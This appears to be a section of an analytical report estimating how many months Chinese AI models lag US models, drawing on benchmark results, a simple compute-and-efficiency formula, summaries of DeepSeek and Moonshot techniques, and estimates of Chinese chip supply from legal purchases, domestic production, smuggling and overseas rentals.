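Eight months is a sound estimate of V4's lag, but it is probably too long for China as a whole. V4 was the best Chinese model CAISI had tested. However, Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days earlier, and it scored almost two points higher on the ECI, with a lag of five months. Although the two models' uncertainty intervals overlap, so V4 may be the better model, an estimate of the national lag shouldn't depend on which company's model a laboratory tested.

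### The British and American tests of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 was far behind in hacking, although it came close to the frontier elsewhere. A week after Moonshot announced it, UK AISI and CAISI published joint results on two tests. One of them, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking, scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 did not achieve it on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20.

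The second test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so in six and seven. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so these figures measure the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them.

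The Decoder reports that UK AISI earlier estimated a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models in hacking, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. At the start of 2025, when open models were furthest behind by AISI's measure, R1 was about a month behind on the ECI, so hacking ability followed a different course from general capability. In tests that CAISI published later, R1 scored 87.5% on the MMLU-Pro exam but solved only 16.7% of the Cybench hacking exercises. Its May 2025 update solved 35.5%.

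### Public tests and held-out tests

The lag tends to be longer on tests that developers can't see. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* found open-weight models eight to ten months behind on eight private benchmarks, and four to six months behind on nine public ones. This fits Epoch AI's warning that developers of open models may train harder towards public tests.

But private benchmarks also tend to be newer and harder, so a weaker model would fall behind on them even if no developer had tuned its models towards the public ones. CAISI's data allow a rough test, because GPT-5.4 mini, the American model in its cost comparison, came close to V4 on public benchmarks. If DeepSeek had tuned V4 towards those benchmarks much more than OpenAI had tuned GPT-5.4 mini, V4 should have done clearly worse on the private PortBench. Instead it scored slightly higher, with 44% against 41%. The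 two models also scored the same on the hacking challenges and on FrontierScience. V4's results therefore look like those of a weaker model on harder tests. However, one pair of models is weak evidence, and OpenAI may have tuned GPT-5.4 mini towards the same public benchmarks.

Chinese companies also don't seem to inflate their published scores more than American ones. SPAR compared 194 developer-reported scores with independent results for the same model and benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average, and the difference between the two countries was not statistically significant. A developer who reports scores honestly can still mislead by choosing which tests to publish. Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 pointed out, 24 of the 35 measured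 vision or agentic work, and none measured hacking, long documents or advanced mathematics.

### One model with several lags

Kimi K3 had no lag in some subjects. It led the rankings for designing web pages and matched Fable 5 at writing kernels, the small programs that determine how efficiently a chip runs a model. But on Epoch's FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was already seven months old. A lag of 4.4 months is an average over such differences, so one could fairly say that China had caught up in web design but not in mathematics or computer security.

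Other Chinese developers shared Moonshot's weakness in mathematics. In March 2026 Aigazine reported that Chinese open-weight models were about seven months behind on FrontierMath and that the gap grew as the problems got harder. This fits CAISI's finding that V4 had almost caught up on contest mathematics, because contest problems, unlike FrontierMath's, have become too easy to separate strong models.

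Estimates also depend on how a laboratory sets up its tests. In the V4 study, CAISI limited every model to one million tokens on PortBench and the hacking challenges and half a million on SWE-Bench Verified, counted by a weighted formula. CAISI says that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of such choices. A common limit is fair in one sense, since tokens cost money, but it penalises a model that uses more tokens to reach the same answer. In scaling01's judgement, Kimi K3 still reasons less efficiently than American models, so more generous limits would probably shorten its measured lag, at a higher cost per task.

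### Unreleased and restricted American models

Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. On 7 April Anthropic made it available only through Project Glasswing, a restricted cybersecurity programme. scaling01 estimates its ECI at 161 (range 158 to 166), higher than any public model's at the time.

The forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* opened with an estimated gap of less than two months, excluding Mythos. One reply argued that the gap was about six months, because Anthropic already had Mythos in February, while Moonshot had probably released Kimi K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. The reply also argued that the best internal model matters more than the best public one in a race to use AI to build better AI.

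Including Mythos widens the score gap. When Kimi K2.6 came out in April, it was 7.6 points behind the best public American model and about 10 points behind Mythos. The backward-looking lag hardly changes, because it depends on when an American model first reached the Chinese level, and Mythos was well above that level. For Kimi K3, the first public model with an equal or higher score was GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March 2026. Starting the count on the day Anthropic's staff got Mythos adds nine days, lengthening the lag from 4.4 months to 4.7.

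Other American models also existed before their release dates, so the full correction is larger. Its size depends on how much longer American companies hold a finished model before release than Chinese companies do. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add a month, but this is a guess, and nobody outside the companies knows the dates needed to check it.

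The forward-looking lag, the time Chinese developers need to reach the best American model, is more sensitive to hidden models. By early August 2026, more than five months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos, no Chinese model in Epoch's data had reached Mythos's estimated score. Kimi K3 came closest, at 157.3, and its uncertainty interval overlaps with Mythos's.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

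From late May 2025 to early August 2026, the lag fluctuated without a trend. Applying the matching rule to Epoch's data for each day of that period gives an average lag of 6.2 months, with a low of 3.3 and a high of 9.4. The average was 6.3 months before the release of Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and 6.1 months after it. The best Chinese and American scores also rose at nearly the same rate. The Chinese score gained 13.5 points a year between R1's May update and Kimi K3, and the American score gained 13.4 points a year between o1 and Fable 5.

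The trend depends on the starting date. A series that begins in spring 2024, with China 14 months behind, shows it catching up rapidly, while one that begins with R1 in January 2025 shows it slipping back. People have also read different trends into the same chart. The title of the forum thread about CAISI's study of V4 describes Chinese models as "falling further behind", but tomwong001, in *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, describes the two lines on CAISI's chart as having similar slopes, with China six to nine months behind throughout.

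The narrower measures also differ on whether the gap is shrinking or growing. AISI's estimates for hacking show open models catching up since the start of 2025, while Epoch's estimates for open models in general show them falling further behind, from three months to four. In July 2026 scaling01 extended the trend lines of two indexes. If those trends held, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on the ECI.

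The gap on the Artificial Analysis index has since widened. By 8 December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all of the top ten places, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, came twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been 4 points. Chinese models were also no longer reliably cheaper to run. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at an average cost of $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01.

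Most of the increase from 4 points to 18 came from the new version of the index introduced in the autumn. The change of version alone widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12. The new version gives more weight to private questions and 55% of the total weight to complex agentic tasks, so it measures more of what is hard for Chinese models. The rest of the increase is real, since the best American score rose by 7 points on the same version of the index in little more than a month, while the best Chinese score rose by 1.

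Those 18 points cannot yet be converted into months, because older American models at MiniMax-M4's level have no scores on the new version. Epoch's September data do not include the autumn releases. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to as much as nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation took effect. The lag on the ECI was above nine months in January 2026, just before Kimi K2.5 came out, so a lag of that length would mark a lasting change only if it lasted beyond the next major Chinese release.

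## How developers catch up through their own work

Chinese developers can reach American levels of capability some months later and with fewer chips, because reaching any given level keeps getting cheaper. The first company to reach a level spends the most, since its followers have better methods, cleaner data and faster chips than it had at the time.

### The falling cost of a given capability

The best-known figures describe the price of running a model. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna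 did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

The price of a new level of performance at first falls 75-fold a year, but two years later it falls 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors reach it too. If so, part of the fall in price is a result of competitors catching up rather than a cause of it.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) finds a much slower fall. Adjusted for model quality, posted prices per token fell by roughly half each year over 2025 and 2026, but the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use so many more tokens. Zhu's index covers posted prices across the market, while Roodman and Bye track the cheapest way to reach a fixed score. Their measure is more relevant to catching up, but both results depend on benchmarks. When Zhu excluded benchmarks whose questions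 may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models barely changed, but the yearly price trend moved by 0.49 log points, two-thirds the size of the main estimate.

A follower has to train a model before it can run one, and training costs fall at a different rate from running costs. Researchers usually measure the fall in training costs by how much less compute is needed each year to train a model of fixed capability. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho estimates that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. At threefold, a training run that needs 90,000 chips today would need 30,000 of the same chips in a year, and at tenfold it would need 9,000.

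The range is wide because the data are poor. One method is to pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with the least compute at successive dates, and measure how fast that compute falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reached its high figure this way. But with only a few models, this method can give absurd rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall 244-million-fold in a year. The other method fits a statistical model to many systems and tends to give lower figures, such as threefold a year. Ho warns that his own model of this kind wrongly assumed that all companies have equally good methods at any one time.

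Even Ho finds it hard to reconcile a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency with the history of the technology. OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would mean a gain of roughly a millionfold, although the two models' designs are not very different. He suspects that much of the gain came from better training data. That matters for catching up because a follower can copy a published design more easily than a private data set.

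### A simple model of the lag

How far a follower lags depends on how fast costs fall, how much more compute the leader has, and how long the leader's methods take to spread.

Suppose capability depends only on effective compute, meaning a developer's compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. Each year, each side's compute grows by a factor of e^c and the efficiency of the best methods by a factor of e^a. The leader has k times as much compute as the follower, and the follower uses the leader's methods d years late.

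Say the leader reaches some level today with compute C and efficiency A. After t years the follower has compute C · e^(ct) / k and efficiency A · e^(a(t − d)). It reaches the leader's old level when the product of the two equals C · A, which requires:

ct + a(t − d) = ln k

Solving for t gives the lag L, in years:

L = (ln k + a·d) / (c + a)

Compute grows fourfold a year, so c = ln 4 = 1.39, and efficiency grows threefold, so a = ln 3 = 1.10. If the leader has four times the compute (k = 4) and its methods take three months to spread (d = 0.25), the lag is (1.39 + 0.27) / (1.39 + 1.10) = 0.67 years, or eight months.

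Most of those eight months come from compute. If methods spread instantly, the lag would still be 6.7 months, and if both sides had equal compute, it would be 1.3 months. Each doubling of the leader's compute advantage adds 3.3 months to the lag. Under the formula, the lag can also shrink while the leader's advantage stays the same. In this example the leader always has 5.3 times the follower's effective compute, but if compute and methods improved faster, the follower would make up that factor in fewer months.

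The inputs are illustrative. Fourfold growth in compute is realistic. The *International AI Safety Report* gives fivefold growth for the largest training runs, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But a fourfold compute advantage is probably too small. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. At the national level, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which gives the United States about seven times as much.

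The table applies the formula to other inputs, with compute growing fourfold a year throughout.

| Leader's compute advantage | Yearly gain in efficiency | Delay before methods spread | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3-fold | 3 months | 8.0 |
| 4 times | 10-fold | 3 months | 6.4 |
| 10 times | 3-fold | 3 months | 12.4 |
| 10 times | 10-fold | 3 months | 9.4 |
| 10 times | 10-fold | none | 7.5 |
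| 10 times | 60-fold | 3 months | 7.3 |

The measured lag on the ECI averaged 6.2 months from May 2025 to August 2026, less than in any row with a tenfold compute advantage. With that advantage and a three-month delay, the formula gives 6.2 months only if Chinese developers get about three times as much out of their compute as assumed (2.6 times if efficiency grows tenfold a year, 3.6 times if it grows threefold). Better engineering or distillation could explain that factor. The factor may also be smaller than it appears, because total spending includes the compute that American companies use to serve their many customers. The gap in compute for training and research may therefore be less than tenfold.

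Several assumptions behind the formula could fail. One is that a new method helps every developer equally, but some methods help more in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. In its experiments, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in very small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. In the extreme case where all efficiency gains depended on a developer's own scale in this way, waiting for methods to spread would not help the follower, and the lag would be ln k / c, or 12 months in the worked example. But Ho points out that capabilities rose in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which he attributes mainly to better data.

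Progress is also less smooth than the formula implies. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's o1, though the figure for o1 is a rough guess. A tenfold disadvantage should have meant a lag of many months, yet R1 matched o1-level American models within about a month. Reasoning was then a new method, worth roughly as much as ten times the compute on some tests, so a developer that learned it quickly could make a large jump. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes cycles in which a leading laboratory finds a new approach and pulls ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap. An average over several years does not show these cycles.

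Finally, the formula is based on the assumptions that the compute advantage stays constant and that all new methods come from the leader. But export controls and data-centre construction could change the compute advantage, and Chinese companies also invent methods of their own.

### How methods spread

Some methods spread because their inventors publish them. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and every developer competing for the lead has built on it. Releasing a model's weights shares more than a paper does, because it reveals the model's design, although not its training data.

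Secrecy delays copying but rarely prevents it, partly because competitors learn something from seeing that a thing is possible. OpenAI didn't publish how it trained o1, but several companies had reasoning models within months. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, also by Ho, gives an example from biology. Google DeepMind released little information about AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting protein shapes, but a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. Researchers also spread what they know by talking to each other and changing employers.

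New Chinese developers show how quickly a company can now learn the basics. Nathan Lambert (2025), who writes the newsletter Interconnects, observed that many Chinese companies got close to the best open models in only six months, and that some had started serious work only after DeepSeek's success. Gul reports that Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025 and within 12 months accounted for nearly a fifth of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Popularity on OpenRouter depends on price as well as quality, so Lambert's comparison is better evidence of capability.

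Copying still takes time and money. A company that understood a rival's new model on the day of its release might need another three months for a training run, according to Ho, which could explain a delay like the one in the worked example. A post-training method could spread faster, since it needs no new pre-training run. Ho also notes that MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would be unnecessary if they could simply copy finished recipes.

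Methods also pass from China to the United States. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, examined research papers from companies in both countries and found that American companies' researchers worked with Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, with only a modest preference for American ones. American patents hardly mention Chinese models, but Jin and colleagues think legal and political caution leads companies to leave some commercial use undisclosed. Open publication by Chinese developers helps China catch up, but it also lets American companies adopt the same improvements and run them on more chips.

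### What Chinese developers have built

DeepSeek's best-documented innovations reduce the calculation or memory a model needs. DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1, is a "mixture of experts" with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses only 37 billion for any one token. A small component inside the model selects which groups of parameters, or experts, process each token. The model can therefore store a great deal of knowledge while doing about as much calculation per token as a much smaller one. Google researchers had developed the general idea years earlier, and DeepSeek's contribution was to use many small experts and spread the work evenly among them.

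A second saving comes from changes to attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. A model normally keeps a record of every earlier token in the chip's memory, and in a long conversation that record can exceed the space available. Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced with V2 in 2024, stores a compressed version. DeepSeek reported that the record was 93% smaller than in its previous large model. Training V2 also cost 42.5% less, mainly because of the mixture of experts.

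MLA reduces memory use, but the model still compares each token with all earlier ones. In V3.2, released in 2025, DeepSeek added sparse attention. A light preliminary step picks the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens, and the full calculation covers only those. For the last token in a text of 100,000 tokens, this makes the full calculation about 49 times smaller. The overall reduction is less, because the preliminary step still covers all earlier tokens. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Fortune that Chinese laboratories had reduced the complexity of attention "by an order of magnitude" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). In V4, DeepSeek combined sparse attention with heavier compression. It reported that V4 Pro, at a length of one million tokens, needed 27% of V3.2's calculation per token and 10% of the memory for its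 record of earlier tokens.

For post-training, DeepSeek developed group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method behind R1's reasoning. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a program marks each one. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make answers that scored above the group's average more likely. If four of 16 answers are correct, the average mark is 0.25, so a correct answer is 0.75 above average and a wrong one is 0.25 below. DeepSeek divides these differences by the spread of marks in the group before adjusting the weights. The usual method at the time needed a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how well an answer would score. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves the compute and memory the second model would need.

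Moonshot's main contribution is to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights after each batch of training text. Keller Jordan, a researcher in the United States, introduced the Muon optimiser in 2024. Moonshot adapted it to large language models and reported that it matched the standard optimiser's results with about half the training compute. Large training runs with Muon tended to become unstable, so Moonshot added a step that limits extreme values when it trained Kimi K2. DeepSeek later used Muon for V4.

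Chinese developers also use many of one another's techniques. Kimi K2 uses DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, and Z.ai adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention for GLM-5 to reduce the computation needed to process long texts. An improvement at one company can reach the others within a release or two, which helps explain why no company has led in China for long.

These savings are real but easy to overstate. DeepSeek calculated its widely cited $5.6 million training cost for V3 by multiplying about 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That figure covers the final training run but leaves out earlier research and failed experiments, so it isn't comparable to an American company's whole budget. American agencies have also alleged that training on American models' outputs let DeepSeek understate the cost, an allegation the Chinese government denies. The reported savings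 are also measured against the developers' own earlier models or standard methods. Leading American companies publish few details of their designs, so outsiders can't tell how many of the Chinese developers' methods those companies were already using.

A shortage of chips seems to have encouraged Chinese work on efficiency. Jin and colleagues found that after the American chip controls of October 2022, Chinese research shifted towards compressing models, running them efficiently and adapting them with little compute. The timing fits this explanation, but Chinese researchers might have moved in this direction anyway as models grew more expensive to run.

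Ho doubts that scarcity gives Chinese companies an advantage in innovation overall. He grants that a company with little compute has more reason to try risky methods that might save compute. But it can't test as many of them, and some ideas can be shown to work only in large experiments. The most important innovations of recent years, including reasoning models, came from companies with a lot of compute. Ho's argument fits the two countries' records better than the idea that Chinese engineers are more efficient. Most of the Chinese methods above make an existing kind of model cheaper, while the first reasoning model came from OpenAI.

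### Researchers and working habits

American companies have an advantage in hiring. Early-career researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, according to Ho. After adjusting for China's lower prices, the American salaries are still about twice as high. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay in the United States.

China nevertheless trains enough researchers to staff many competitive laboratories. Lambert described visiting Z.ai, Moonshot, Meituan, Xiaomi and other organisations in *Notes from inside China's AI labs* (May 2026). He was struck that students worked on the main models alongside permanent staff. He thought they had an advantage because the field's central problem kept changing, from training larger models to teaching them to reason and then to building agents. He saw students as used to learning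 new subjects quickly and less attached to fixed ideas about what ought to work.

Lambert also noticed that Chinese developers seemed less concerned with personal status than those in Western laboratories, and preferred to build post-training data in-house instead of buying it. They used Claude enthusiastically, despite the ban on its use in China, and were desperate for more Nvidia chips. So even the work Chinese companies do themselves depends partly on American tools.

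The visitors saw what their hosts wanted to show them. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, by another member of the group, cautions that everyone they met was trying to make a good impression. The notes make it plausible that Chinese laboratories organise research well, but they don't compare results from laboratories with and without these habits, so they can't show by how many months this shortens the lag.

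### Whether developers improve most where they lag

A larger dataset shows that catching up is common among AI developers in general. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) studied ratings based on users' votes on Arena. Their data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. They used separate ratings for eight categories of request, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

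They looked at what happened when a developer's best model gave way to a new one. For 12 developers with enough releases, they recorded how far the old model had trailed the best rival in each category and how much the new model improved there. This gave them 106 releases and 848 observations, to which they fitted a regression:

improvement = β × gap + developer's usual improvement in that category + general improvement in that category that quarter + error

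The second and third terms on the right prevent some misleading comparisons. For example, if every developer gained in coding in the same quarter, that shared gain would not count as catching up. The estimate of β was 0.48 (standard error 0.12), meaning that when a developer trailed by ten more points in a category, its next model typically improved by 4.8 points more. The estimate was positive for ten of the 12 developers.

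Part of such a pattern can arise by chance. If bad luck makes a model's measured rating too low, its gap looks too large, and its successor then seems to improve more than it really did. Raman and colleagues corrected for this and also measured the effect by randomly splitting one set of votes in half. Chance alone produced a slope of about 0.10, far below 0.48.

Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models on Arena shrank by 53%, and the gap between the first and fiftieth shrank by 66%. As with other Arena results, some of this narrowing may reflect users' difficulty in telling strong models apart.

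Raman and colleagues separated the gap into the developer's own weakness and the rival's strength. Developers improved more where their own model was weak, but a stronger rival didn't predict a better new model (coefficient −0.08, standard error 0.12). If copying the leader drove most improvement, followers should have improved more when the leader was stronger, because they had more to copy. The result is weak evidence against copying as the main source of improvement, because the margin of error leaves room for a modest effect and developers may learn from a rival other than the best one in a category.

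The study can't establish why developers improve where they lag. Raman and colleagues theorize that weak areas are easier to improve and that competition on public leaderboards rewards the effort, but they stress that their data don't show that leaderboards cause the pattern. They estimate β by developer, not by country, so their result doesn't measure how fast China is catching up with the United States. Ratings also don't show whether a company fixed its weakness in coding by inventing a better training method or by training on answers from a rival's model.

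## How computing power limits the follower

Chinese developers need chips whether they invent a method, copy one or train on the answers of a rival's model. In the lag model above, the leader's larger supply of compute accounts for most of the delay.

### Training, experiments and serving customers

A developer divides its chips among three jobs, and a shortage hurts each one differently. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 58 days on 2,000 chips. With only 500 chips, it would have taken almost eight months, putting the finished model almost six months further behind. The developer could instead train a smaller model in the original time, but it would be weaker.

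Developers use more compute testing ideas on small models than in final training runs. When a company short of chips cuts back on these experiments, each new model improves less and the company depends more on what others publish, though no particular release comes out late.

Serving customers takes much of the rest of a developer's computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research and serving users. A developer that can't serve everyone has to turn customers away or raise prices, and then has less money for the next model. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, although low prices are also a cause. If a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can run the model on their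 own chips, which eases the shortage, but those companies also collect the fees.

Pre-training depends mostly on how fast a chip does arithmetic. Generating answers depends more on the speed of the chip's memory, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again and again. Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that teaches reasoning, needs both fast arithmetic and fast memory, because the model has to generate many answers as it trains. A chip that is good at running models for customers can therefore also help to train a reasoning model.

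### How much compute each side has

Analysts compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of the H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The unit does not account for memory or software, so it is a better guide to pre-training than to serving.

Epoch AI's median estimates are that, at the end of 2025, OpenAI used computing power equivalent to 1.7 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. These estimates are very uncertain. Google DeepMind's 90% interval is wide, from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between the laboratory and its other businesses.

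ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total for all of China at 2.8 million, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The five American laboratories' total of 6.1 million is more than twice the central estimate and above the top of the interval.

Chinese model developers have only part of China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that most AI chips are probably used by others, such as cloud customers, rather than by the leading laboratories. The five American laboratories used about 31% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the main chip designers had sold worldwide. With the same share of China's compute, Chinese developers would have about 860,000 among them, half as many as OpenAI alone.

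A second ChinaTalk analysis estimated how much compute China's AI industry would need for its known workloads, and also got 2.8 million. ChinaTalk describes this method as less precise and more reliant on guesswork, so the close agreement may be partly luck. ChinaTalk's first analysis put the chips physically inside China at 1.8 million, or 9% of the world total. Epoch AI's estimate, based on customs and production data, is similar at about 10%. But ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from Epoch, so this agreement is also weak evidence that the estimates are right.

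### Where Chinese compute comes from

ChinaTalk's first count separates four sources. The shares in the last column follow from its central estimates.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
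| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |

**Legal purchases.** Chinese companies bought about 198,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the American controls began. On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) describes the rules. The limits for chips depended on both arithmetic speed and the speed of connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its A100 and H100 and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The H800 did arithmetic about as fast as the H100. Chinese customers bought about 237,000 A800s and H800s before BIS restricted those too in October 2023.

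Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the H200 but very fast memory. Chinese companies bought 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although ChinaTalk thinks an H20 may be better than an H100 at serving customers. Washington began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, but Beijing then restricted imports of the chip. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow H200 sales. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the H200 the most powerful AI chip ever approved for China. Exporters must certify that these sales won't leave American customers short of chips, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) described the shipments as held up by regulation, and ChinaTalk left them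 out of its count.

**Chinese-made chips.** Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the domestic total, with about 1.25 million Ascend chips. Alibaba's chip unit comes next with 470,000 weaker chips. Some of this hardware includes foreign-made parts. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* describes how Huawei's Ascend programme obtained processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and how banned Samsung memory reached China weakly soldered to cheap chips so that buyers could remove it.

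Huawei's most powerful chip performs about half as well as an H100, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Memory is now Huawei's main constraint, and without foreign memory that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028. American controls on chipmaking equipment make it expensive for China to raise output. BIS extended these controls in December 2024, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

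Developers have also found Chinese chips hard to train on, which Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes to unstable and poorly documented software. By 2025, Chinese developers had used domestic chips to train only two of the notable models developed entirely in China, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model. DeepSeek did adapt V4 to Huawei's hardware, and Reuters reported that some of the training ran on Ascend chips. But Cunningham, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, points out that "training" covers everything from pre-training to later stages that need much less computing power, and Huawei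 didn't specify which stage it meant. Meituan's LongCat 2.0, built without Nvidia chips, is better evidence that domestic hardware can handle all of a model's training.

**Smuggled chips.** American prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. The Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) added up such allegations and reached almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It adjusted this total for false allegations and undetected smuggling, and made a separate estimate from the number of Chinese dealers and the size of their sales. Combining the two estimates gave 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is higher than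 ChinaTalk's figure mainly because Epoch assumes that more of the chips were from Nvidia's newest generation.

Trade records also point to large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

**Chips rented abroad.** A Chinese company could legally rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia that it could not legally import. Such rentals are probably the largest source of computing power for Chinese developers, and certainly the one whose size is least known. ChinaTalk's estimate relies on a few documented projects, such as a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor, and on a multiplier to account for unreported ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the total between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound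 is well above the combined use of the five American laboratories, so it reflects uncertainty in the data more than a realistic possibility.

The distance between China and the data centres probably doesn't stop Chinese companies from using this compute for large training runs. The chips in a training run have to exchange data quickly with one another, but not with the engineers who started it. Moonshot rents the compute it trains on and prefers overseas providers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the compute this way, because it thinks signals take too long to travel between China and the data centres.

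### The remote-access rule of November 2026

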